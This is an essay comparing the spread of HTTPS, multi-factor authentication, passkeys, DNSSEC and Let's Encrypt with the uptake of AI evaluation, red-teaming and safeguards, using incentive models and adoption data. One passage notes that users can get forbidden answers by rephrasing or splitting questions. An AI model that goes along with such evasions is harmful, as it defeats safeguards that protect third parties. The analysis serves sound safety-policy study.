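# How HTTPS, multi-factor authentication and passkeys spread, and what that suggests for AI safety practices

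## The web and AI practices being compared

HTTPS, multi-factor authentication (MFA) and passkeys protect people who use the web. HTTPS encrypts what passes between a browser and a website. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides a password at sign-in, and a passkey replaces the password. All three went from rare to common, at different speeds, through a combination of free tools, changed settings, rules set by browser makers and other gatekeepers, public pressure and law.

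Companies that train AI models or build products on them try to prevent harm by testing the models for dangerous abilities, hiring people to attack them, and filtering their inputs and outputs. Most of these practices are still voluntary, and web security engineers have worked for years on getting voluntary protections adopted. Whether their methods would work for AI depends first on what each practice does and how anyone could tell that it had spread.

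### HTTPS

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, sends everything unencrypted. Whoever runs the network in between, whether a café, an internet provider or a state agency with access to a cable, can read a page and change it on the way. HTTPS sends the same messages through a channel encrypted by Transport Layer Security. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a study by engineers at Google, Cisco and Mozilla, this prevents outsiders from reading or altering the traffic and assures the browser that it has reached the intended server.

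That last assurance depends on a certificate. The operator of a site creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one on the server and sends the public one to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the site. It then signs the certificate, a small file that links the domain name to the public key. When a browser connects, the server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the CA's signature against a built-in list of authorities, checks that the certificate matches the site's name and is in date, and agrees new encryption keys with the server for that session. If a check fails, the browser warns the visitor. Browser makers strongly influence which authorities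 stay on the list, and sites have little reason to buy certificates from a CA that browsers no longer trust.

HTTPS protects only against attackers on the network, and even then an eavesdropper can often see the site's name and the size of the messages. It does not protect a site whose own code lets in hostile scripts. A certificate shows only who controls a domain, so a fraudster who registers a name one letter away from a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and browsers may then load the fake page without a warning.

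### Multi-factor authentication and passkeys

Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024) follows the usual scheme, which sorts proofs of identity into something a person knows (a password), has (a phone or a hardware key) or is (a fingerprint). MFA requires at least two different kinds, so a password plus a security question does not qualify. The second proof may be a code sent by text message or voice call, a short-lived code from an app or a small hardware token, a phone prompt that the user taps to approve, a smart card, or a security key that plugs into the computer.

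Forms of multi-factor authentication differ a good deal in strength. Any of them stops a thief who has only a stolen password, but a person can type a code into the wrong page. An attacker who copies a bank's sign-in page can collect the password and code together and enter both on the real bank's site before the code expires. Phone prompts have a similar weakness, since a victim who believes the sign-in is genuine will approve it.

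Passkeys remove the thing to be typed. When a user creates one, the user's device generates a key pair for that site alone; the site stores the public key and the private key stays on the user's devices. At the next sign-in:

1. The site sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The browser hands the challenge to the device, along with the domain it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a key that belongs to that domain, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
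4. The device signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature with the public key on file.

On a look-alike site the process fails at the third step, however convincing the page or hurried the victim, because the device holds no key for the false domain. Relaying the challenge from the real site does not help the attacker either, since the signed reply includes the domain the browser was visiting. A thief who steals the site's database gets public keys, which are useless for signing in. The scheme depends on HTTPS, which is how the browser knows what domain it has reached. Its weak point is any fallback that still opens the account, such as a password or an emailed link, because attackers will target that instead.

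A passkey can count as MFA by itself because it combines a device with a fingerprint or PIN, so statistics on passkeys and MFA overlap.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, safeguards and safety frameworks

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of company practices that the UK government published just before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, distinguishes two ways of examining a model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a fixed set of questions about exploiting software flaws. It is useful because it gives numbers that others can reproduce. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try whatever might make the model misbehave. This finds faults that nobody thought to test for, but the results of one exercise are hard to compare with those of the next.

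Both depend heavily on when the testing happens and what testers are allowed to access. The catalogue recommends tests before, during and after training, and again after release. It also recommends that developers give outside evaluators a version of the model without its safety measures, because some users will find a way round them. Testers who have only the public product can learn how well its protections work at the time, but much less about what the model can do without them.

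Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model in use. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching accounts for signs of misuse, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries. None is reliable alone. Users can sometimes get a forbidden answer by rephrasing the question or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, so the review suggests combining several measures.

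A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model reaches the "High" tier if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards and security controls. If a model could open up new routes to such harm, it reaches "Critical", and the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until protections meet a set standard. Among other developers, Cohere also covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, while xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

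Which of these practices a company can carry out depends on whether it develops models, deploys them, or both. Frontier developers train the most capable models, while many other developers train smaller or more specialised ones or adapt existing models. A deployer builds a product or service on a model, usually another company's. For example, an insurer might build a claims assistant on a model it rents. The developer controls training and can test for dangerous capabilities. The deployer decides who gets access and for what, and only the deployer can test the finished product in its setting. The UK catalogue notes that this testing requires information that only the developer has.

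### What counts as adoption

Adoption is the share of those who could use a practice that do use it, and both the numerator and the denominator can be defined in more than one way. Felt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob, who each search Google for cats and read the same nine results. Google's page uses HTTPS and the nine results do not. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is secure, or 10%. Bob opens each result in the same window and then presses the back button, which loads Google's page again. Half of his page loads are secure, although he and Alice exposed the same nine pages to the network.

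Google's engineers added a measure of time spent on each page to Chrome because of this worry about tabs. Counting every background request distorts the measurement further. Someone who spends half an hour on an insecure page that makes one request and half an hour on a secure page that makes nine will be counted as 90% secure.

HTTPS adoption also varied widely when measured by websites instead of visits. The same study found that in February 2017, 87% of the hundred most popular sites on a global ranking could serve HTTPS, compared with 40% of nearly a million sites on a longer list and 10% of some 101 million internet addresses that answered a scan. However, only 23% of the top hundred sent visitors to the secure version by default. That figure excludes twenty Google sites, which failed on a technicality in how their addresses forward visitors.

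*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest-running series, which comes from Chrome. HTTPS rose from roughly 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. Much of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. No CA can issue a certificate for these because nobody in particular owns an address like 192.168.0.1. Excluding them raises the figure for Chrome on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%.

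Firefox's figures are lower. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, reports HTTPS use of just over 80% at the end of 2024, on an old measure known to under-report. A few weeks later, a new measure that counted loads secure from the start gave 90.4%. The paper also reports 96.8% in North America and an average of 72.2% across ten of the world's least developed countries. A high average is less reassuring than it seems because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one insecure page load.

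MFA adoption is hard to measure because it happens in stages. Okta, which sells sign-in software to employers, distinguishes the share of customers who have bought a product that includes MFA, the share who have configured it, the share of users who have enrolled, the share who signed in with it during a month, and the share of all sign-ins that involved it. A company can do well on the early measures and badly on the late ones. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) reports that 70% of workforce users signed in with MFA in January 2025. Only 14% of users signed in with a method that resists fake sites. The 70% figure is probably the best recent one because it comes from records of actual sign-ins, but it covers only employees and contractors of organisations that pay Okta for sign-in software, so it is weak evidence about personal accounts.

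Surveys of firms give lower figures. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 47% of businesses had two-factor authentication, up from 40% in the government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025). Firms that have it may not require it. Nearly a quarter of the security professionals in a survey covered by Sataua (2026), in *‘The gap was not the awareness’*, said MFA was optional where they worked.

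The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the passkey standards, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use, based on public data and its own deployment figures. The estimate counts credentials, so a person with passkeys on ten sites adds ten to it, and it does not give the share of people or accounts that have passkeys. In the alliance's survey of consumers, 75% had enabled at least one passkey, but only 49% used them regularly where they could. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password.

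| Practice | Where it stands | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 30–45% in 2015; 95–99% from about 2020 | Page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues |
| MFA | 70% in January 2025 | Workforce users of one provider who signed in with MFA that month | Liu |
| Passkeys | About 5 billion in May 2026 | Credentials in use, by estimate | FIDO Alliance |
| AI evaluation, red-teaming and safeguards | No comparable figure | | |

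The last row is empty partly because nobody in AI can observe safety practices the way browsers can observe HTTPS use. Chrome and Firefox can record, for a large sample of users, whether each page load was secure. Red-teaming takes place inside a company or under contract to it, and outsiders usually hear of it only if somebody publishes an account. Bengio and colleagues report that public information is scarce, that safety frameworks have no standardised external audits, and that policymakers can see little of how developers and deployers test their systems.

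Better disclosure would not be enough to measure adoption, because there is no agreed unit to count. A page load either used HTTPS or did not, but an evaluation may be an afternoon with a public question set or months of work by outside specialists with access to an unprotected model. A simple tally would count both the same. There is no agreed denominator either. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the share of developers this represents depends on how small a developer still qualifies. Weighting by use would favour the few companies with the most users and hide everyone else, much as page loads hid the many small websites in 2017. Outside groups grade the big developers on quality, but those grades don't measure how widespread a practice is.

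The few survey figures on deployers disagree. In the UK survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of those had cyber security practices to manage its risks, or about 7% of all businesses. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organisations assessed the security of their AI tools in 2026, up from 37% a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Authentication in 2026* (2026). The questions differ, and the British sample includes many very small firms. Both surveys are also about security, so a company could answer yes to either without having tested what its model will say to a customer.

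## Why useful protections go unadopted

An organisation can know that a protection works and still have sound reasons to go without it. Anderson and Moore's 2006 research review, *The Economics of Information Security*, attributes security failures to bad incentives at least as often as to bad design. It compares an insecure computer on the internet to air pollution or traffic congestion, because the computer's owner does not bear the full consequences. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. Around 2000, for example, a typical virus used the machines it infected to flood the website of a company such as Microsoft. The economist Hal Varian observed that a person might well pay $20 to stop a virus wiping their own hard disk, but not to prevent an attack on somebody else.

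The incentive is weaker still when buyers cannot judge quality. Anderson and Moore borrow the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, and it soon falls to about $1,000. Software buyers likewise cannot check a vendor's claims about security, and often the vendor does not know whether they are true either. A careful vendor therefore struggles to charge more than a careless one. Paid seals of approval may not help. Edelman found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor, probably because dubious companies had more use for the seal.

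### A rule for adoption

Some protections also become more valuable as more people use them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, built a model in which each user adopts once the benefit, which grows with the number of other adopters, exceeds the cost. With rewards and penalties as a separate term, the rule is that an organisation adopts when

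*b* + *e* × *n* + *g* ≥ *c*

Here *b* is the private benefit, which the organisation gets whatever others do, and *n* is the number of adopters, including the organisation. Each adopter adds *e* to the benefit. Any reward for adopting, or penalty avoided, from a gatekeeper such as a browser maker or a government is *g*, and *c* is the cost. Ozment and Schechter mostly use a curve on which each new adopter adds less than the one before, but this formula uses a straight line to make the arithmetic easier.

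Suppose adopting a protection costs the first of 100 organisations 1, the second 2, and so on up to 100. Each adopter gets a private benefit of 20, plus 0.5 for every adopter, including itself, and there is no gatekeeper. At first only the 20 organisations with the lowest costs adopt. Their adoption raises the benefit by 10, which brings in the next ten. The number of adopters then rises to 35, 38, 39 and finally 40, where it stops because the 41st organisation would gain 40.5 at a cost of 41.

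Stopping at 40 is bad for the group. If the 41st organisation adopted, it would lose 0.5, but the other 40 would gain 20 between them. If all 100 adopted, total benefits would exceed total costs by 1,950, compared with 780 at 40 adopters. However, each adopter would then receive 70, so the 30 organisations with costs above 70 would be worse off. Ozment and Schechter point out that somebody must either compensate or compel these losers, and that compensation is hard to arrange when the gains are spread thinly over many winners.

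Cutting every organisation's cost by 10 raises adoption from 40 to 60. Adoption rises by twice the size of the cut because each new adopter makes joining slightly more attractive to the next. A cut of 30 raises adoption to 100, as does a penalty of 30 on organisations that stay out. The penalty leaves the 30 organisations with the highest costs worse off than if nobody had adopted, whereas after the cut even the organisation with the highest cost breaks even. Paying for a cost cut is therefore likely to meet less resistance than imposing a penalty.

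| Lever | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Free tools, automation, subsidies | Lowers the cost |
| Protection on by default | Lowers the cost, because nobody has to decide or set anything up |
| Platform mandate, legal requirement, government purchasing rule | Adds a penalty or reward |
| Warning labels and public rankings | Add a penalty through lost customers, and raise the private benefit of quality that buyers can now see |
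| Liability | Raises the private benefit, because harm to others becomes the organisation's own expense |
| Agreement to adopt together | Raises the number of adopters |

Liability can matter more than the security budget. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card payment unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously.

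The private benefit matters most at the start. If it were zero and every organisation faced a cost of 30, nobody would adopt until 59 others had, and after that everyone would. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. One remedy is to require enough organisations to adopt to pass the tipping point, but a mandate can easily cover too few. By 2006 Visa and Mastercard had made HTTPS compulsory for online merchants, but the web still had fewer than 300,000 certificates, against 40 million registered names under .com alone.

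Secure Shell (SSH), a tool for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection, did not have this problem. *Lessons from the Success of SSH* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) found that SSH did the same job as telnet, the unencrypted tool it replaced, and was easier to use. People mostly log in to computers belonging to their own organisation, so a company that switched got nearly all the benefit immediately.

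Other adopters can also reduce the benefit of a protection. Anderson and Moore cite work by Kunreuther and Heal on protections that make other people's precautions less necessary. For example, a flat owner whose neighbours install sprinklers faces less danger from fire and may not install their own. If each adopter in the earlier example subtracted 0.5 from the benefit instead of adding it, adoption would stop at 13.

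### DNSSEC and DANE

Protections that let one party check another's identity are particularly hard to get started. Suppose some email senders sign their messages and others do not. A recipient who gets an unsigned message cannot tell whether it is forged or comes from an honest sender who does not sign yet. Recipients who accept unsigned messages lose most of the benefit of signing, but those who reject them miss mail from everyone who has not yet adopted it.

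Ozment and Schechter hoped that a protection for the Domain Name System (DNS) would help with this problem. DNS turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. Its original design gave computers no way to check that an answer was genuine. The protection, DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), adds signatures. The owner of example.com signs its records, the operator of .com vouches for that owner's key, and the operator of the system's root vouches for the key of .com. Software that holds only the root's key can then verify the whole chain. The user is protected only if the domain's owner signs its records and the resolver, the server that looks up names on the user's behalf, checks the signatures.

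In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected DNSSEC to spread widely, helped by requirements on US government agencies, subsidised software and links with other technologies, though they were unsure how fast. Almost twenty years later it had not spread widely. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts DNSSEC checking at 36% and signed domains at 7% in 2025. The trade site CircleID argues that only the 7% reflects domain owners' choices, since the 36% depends largely on which resolvers internet providers use.

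One reason for the low figure is that DNSSEC gives a single domain owner little benefit. Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part III*, by Eric Rescorla, points out that it mainly protects numerical addresses, and that anyone serious about security encrypts the connection anyway. Setup is also awkward, because the owner often has to copy records by hand from one company's website to another's, and a mistake can take the domain offline.

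Adoption has been much higher where somebody has made it easier or more rewarding. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) scanned 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% had correct signatures. Among the 20 largest DNS operators, the two that switch DNSSEC on by default, Google Domains and OVH, reached about 45% and 44%. None of the others passed 3%, and seven did not offer it. Discounts seem to help too. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) identifies them as the main reason for adoption under the Czech, Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch national domains, and puts the Dutch rate at 51%. The Dutch government and registry also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so the effect of price alone is uncertain.

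DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE), published in 2012, was meant to make DNSSEC more useful. Any CA that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless CA puts every site at risk. With DANE, a domain's owner publishes a signed DNS record that specifies which certificate or CA is valid for the site. A browser that checks the record can reject a certificate that another CA issued by mistake. The record can also authenticate a certificate that the owner made without a CA.

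No major browser adopted DANE. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, attribute the failure mainly to a standoff. Sites gained nothing from publishing DANE records until browsers read them, and browser makers had no reason to read records that hardly any site published. A site that published them would still have needed an ordinary certificate for visitors with older browsers, so DANE would have meant extra work for years. Let's Encrypt, the free CA that Aas and colleagues founded, avoided the standoff because a CA that browsers already trusted had vouched for its certificates.

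Browser makers had technical objections as well. ImperialViolet's *Why not DANE in browsers* (2015), by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, describes a test in which 4–5% of users could not fetch an unusual DNS record, probably because equipment on their networks blocked it. Requiring the lookup to succeed would cut those users off, while ignoring failures would let an attacker get around the protection by blocking the lookup. DNSSEC also relied on short encryption keys that browser makers were working to remove from HTTPS. Chrome had supported something close to DANE for a while, but dropped it partly because hardly anyone used it.

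A later design avoided the lookups by having the website's server deliver the records, and Mozilla paid for a version in Firefox. Shumon Huque, who worked on the design, describes its failure in APNIC's *Whither DANE?* (2019). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was about to approve it in March 2018. Some of DANE's supporters then objected that an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could remove the records. They wanted browsers to remember which sites used DANE and require it at the next visit. Browser makers refused. They had tried a similar scheme, in which one mistake by a site could lock out its visitors. Huque thinks the supporters should have accepted the weaker version so that browsers would at least start using DANE.

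By then there was also less to gain from DANE, because Let's Encrypt had made ordinary certificates free and public logs of newly issued certificates had made fraudulent ones easier to spot. Rescorla gives both reasons, but he helped found Let's Encrypt and argued one side of the 2018 dispute, so he is not a neutral source. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), browsers still commonly lacked support for DANE.

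DANE did better in email. Mail servers usually have a more reliable connection to DNS than a browser in a hotel, and a large hosting company can change both its customers' mail servers and their DNS records. Viktor Dukhovni's monthly reports, which Huque cites, showed that more than a million email domains used DANE in 2019, and that their mail servers were concentrated in about 4,500 domains. Rescorla, drawing on later data from Dukhovni and Wes Hardaker, puts the number of email domains using DANE at about 3 million around the end of 2021.

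### Safety testing among competing AI developers

A developer that tests a model for longer pays for staff and computing, and it releases the model later. Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays a model for more tests may lose market share to less cautious firms. The cost in the rule therefore has two parts, the direct expense of testing and any market share lost to rivals that skip the tests.

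In an invented example, each of five developers gains 20 from thorough testing and spends 10 on it, and a developer that tests loses 5 to each rival that does not. Testing leaves a developer 10 better off if the other four also test, but 10 worse off if they all skip the tests, because it loses 20 to them. Each developer would therefore test if it were sure that the others would, so a credible joint promise might be enough. But suppose that a developer that skips the tests also gains the 5 that each testing rival loses to it. When the other four test, skipping is now worth 20 and testing only 10. Every developer does better by skipping whatever the others do, so a promise will not hold unless somebody penalises those who break it.

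Writing on AI often describes a pessimistic scenario, a race to the bottom. In the version in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one company cuts testing to release sooner and the others feel pressure to match it. All of them end up with less safety than they would prefer and roughly the same positions in the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a formal model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and slowing down is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

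*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. People chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain the results. But the players were not running companies, and the game assumed that unsafe development is faster, which is disputed.

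*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to mean that the company will host embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The rule predicts this difference, because hosting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing development does.

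Other people expect safety work to benefit the developers who do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers towards less testing, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, believes developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the backlash from the public and regulators.

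Anthropic's history is evidence both for and against the idea that caution hurts a company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that the company, which has urged more caution than its competitors, had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. Its focus on business customers and coding tools may account for much of that success, though. When it refused a Trump administration request to remove guardrails from its models, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

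The commercial argument is probably right about some kinds of testing. Customers benefit directly from a model that makes fewer mistakes or is harder to trick, so a developer can hope to be paid for that improvement if customers can see the difference. But testing whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon mostly protects people who are not customers.

Fear of a backlash is a weaker incentive than it looks, because the backlash would hit the whole industry. A careful developer pays for its own tests and still suffers if a careless rival causes an accident. Varian's model of such risks, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, predicts that reliability falls as more participants join. The expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* who raised Three Mile Island also suggested a mutual insurer, which developers would jointly own and use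 to monitor one another. Sharing the cost of accidents would at least give them a reason to inspect each other's tests.

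## Making the practice free and automatic

Making a protection cheaper and easier to adopt leads organisations that gain little from it to use it, without penalising anyone. The best-known example is Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. Earlier authorities had given away some certificates or automated part of the work, but none had combined the two.

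### What a certificate used to cost

In mid-2015 the five largest CAs that sold certificates charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate, according to Aas and colleagues. Prices ran from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated these certificates identically. A wildcard certificate, which covers all of a site's subdomains, cost $766 on average. One CA, StartCom, had given certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them. That became a problem when the Heartbleed software flaw forced many sites to cancel theirs.

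The work involved also deterred site owners. They had to choose a CA, generate a key pair, write a signing request, prove control of the domain, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then change the server's settings, usually by copying commands from a tutorial. Even when the CA answered at once, administrators often took more than an hour to install the certificate, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were set up correctly, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. About a fifth of trusted certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

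A shop that took card payments could take all this on, but the owner of a hobby site had little reason to, because visitors got most of the benefit.

### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt began as two projects. In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, was designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was planning a free CA. The two groups merged their projects in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service.

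The protocol, ACME, defines an exchange of messages between the CA and a client, which is a program on the website's server:

1. The client creates a key pair and registers the public key with the CA. This serves as an account, and the client signs its later messages with the private key.
2. The client sends an order that lists the domain names the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, the CA replies with a random value, the token, and a list of ways to prove control of the domain.
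4. The client usually puts the token in a file at a fixed address on the site and tells the CA that the file is ready.
5. The CA tries to fetch the file. Only somebody who controls the site should have been able to put it there.
6. The client sends a signing request with the site's public key, and the CA returns a signed certificate.

The client renews a certificate by repeating the exchange before the old one expires. Nobody at the CA takes part, and its staff cannot issue certificates by hand. An owner can also prove control by publishing the token in a DNS record, which Let's Encrypt requires for wildcard certificates.

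A machine can do the check at step 5 because it has a yes-or-no answer, but that answer can be wrong. In early 2018 Franz Rosén found that another of Let's Encrypt's checking methods was unsafe at many hosting companies that put several customers on one server, because some let customers upload certificates for domains they did not own. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it. An attacker might also divert the CA's request as it crosses the internet, so Let's Encrypt sends it from several places at once. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) describes a plan to raise the number of places from five to seven in November 2026.

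Website operators also had to install the certificate. EFF's client, Certbot, rewrites the settings of common web server programs, tests the result and undoes its changes if a test fails. In late 2018 and early 2019, half of the internet addresses that requested certificates from Let's Encrypt used Certbot, but those addresses accounted for only 16% of the certificates. This suggests that Certbot appealed mostly to people who ran a single server.

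### Why free and automatic depend on each other

A CA that gives away millions of certificates cannot afford to have a person look at each one, so it has to automate. Aas and colleagues argue that automation also loses much of its value if certificates aren't free, because somebody has to arrange the payment and keep it working. If a site owner's credit card expires, an automatic renewal fails. A hosting company with a million customers would have to pay for a million certificates or bill each customer, and most would probably do neither.

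Let's Encrypt also pushed site owners towards automation by issuing certificates that lasted only 90 days, while other CAs sold ones that lasted a year or more. Few people want to renew by hand four times a year, but it was still feasible for those who could not automate. Short lifetimes also limit the damage from a stolen key, since some browsers do not check whether a CA has cancelled a certificate. In January 2019, 2.2% of the popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites, even though Let's Encrypt certificates had to be renewed more often.

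Let's Encrypt has since relied on automation even more heavily. It stopped emailing owners about expiring certificates in 2025, partly because so many had automated renewal (ISRG, 2025). Its default certificate lifetime will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days a year later. By 2029 no publicly trusted CA will be able to issue a certificate valid for longer than 47 days, so customers of commercial CAs will need automation almost as much as Let's Encrypt's users.

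None of this would have helped if browsers had rejected the certificates. A new CA can ask browser and operating system makers to add it to their lists of trusted CAs, but the change reaches people only when they update their devices, which on Android phones could take years. ISRG first tried to buy a signing key that browsers already trusted, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, but its few offers failed. In October 2014 it reached an agreement with IdenTrust, a CA that browsers already trusted, to sign Let's Encrypt's own certificate, which is called cross-signing. Browsers could then trace a Let's Encrypt certificate back to IdenTrust, so the certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start. In a retrospective on its first ten years, ISRG (2025) writes that it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust. All the major browser and operating system makers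 had accepted Let's Encrypt's own key by August 2018.

### Hosting companies and small sites

Many owners of small sites rent space from a hosting company that controls the server. Before Let's Encrypt, these companies often offered no HTTPS, or expected customers to buy a certificate and upload it themselves. Because Let's Encrypt certificates were free and a program could fetch them, a host could set up HTTPS for every customer without asking them to do anything. By 2019 around 200 hosts had built this into their systems. Wix, a service for building websites, had nearly 4 million domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates, and the hosting group Unified Layer had almost 34 million.

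Control panels, the software hosts give customers to manage their sites, spread HTTPS further. One plug-in for cPanel, a widely used panel, obtained the certificates for about half of all domains that had one from Let's Encrypt. Certbot, a client that administrators install themselves, obtained them for about 11%. Hosts and software makers therefore brought HTTPS to far more sites through a few dozen decisions than individual administrators did by installing a client.

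Let's Encrypt did best among sites with little traffic. In January 2019 it supplied 5% of the thousand most popular sites with HTTPS, 20% of the top hundred thousand and 35% of the top million. Only 3.6% of new secure connections in the test version of Firefox relied on it. It is uncertain how much Let's Encrypt contributed to the overall rise in HTTPS, because its share is much larger by websites than by visits, and because browser makers were pressing sites to adopt HTTPS during the same years.

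A free service also attracts people who end up not using it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) found that, in the service's first months, only 54% of the domains that had obtained a certificate were using it. About 15% did not renew. Some owners were apparently just curious, and a few of the certificates went to fraudulent sites. The number of certificates issued was therefore a poor guide to the number of protected sites, at least at first.

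### Scale and budget

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff the following spring. Two-thirds of the money went on staff, mostly engineers who maintained the system, so costs hardly rose as the number of certificates grew.

Let's Encrypt served over 750 million websites in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026). It issues six to ten million certificates a day, according to Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Builds ClickHouse Data Warehouse as Hickory DNS Ships Security Release* (2026). Tax filings in ProPublica's *Internet Security Research Group* show that spending by ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, had risen to $7.9 million by 2024. ISRG now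 runs other projects too, and about half of its spending in the first ten months of 2025 went to Let's Encrypt. If the share was similar in 2024, the service cost about $4 million for some 490 million websites, or less than one cent each. The real cost is somewhat higher because companies also donate services.

The service still needs funding, and corporate sponsors provided 83% of it in 2018. In 2023 ISRG spent $2.7 million more than it received, though it made up part of the shortfall in 2024. Its retrospective describes the awkward position of a charity whose service is easy to take for granted because site owners never need to think about it.

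Concentration also has risks. In January 2022 a technical error forced Let's Encrypt to cancel about two million certificates. A later addition to ACME lets a CA tell clients to renew early, so sites can replace their certificates before a mass cancellation takes effect.

The same automation makes later security changes easier. After news in December 2026 of weaknesses in encryption algorithms, Portnoy and Warren (2026) wrote in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. Their post still included instructions for users, but EFF can do most of the engineering once, whereas under the old system each website owner would have had to work out the change alone.

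### Free software for testing AI models

Tools for testing AI models are already free to download. In May 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a toolkit for building and running evaluations. A researcher writes a test, and Inspect runs it on the model, scores the answers and keeps a detailed log. It can handle tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses software. A companion library holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour, so a tester can often start from a shared set of questions.

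AISI lists several organisations that rely on Inspect. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Other government institutions have also adopted it.

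These organisations test models for a living, so free software made their existing work cheaper. It is harder to tell whether it has led anyone to start testing. Let's Encrypt gained users who had never had a certificate, mostly through hosting companies, but AISI reports no similar route for Inspect to reach a small company with a chatbot.

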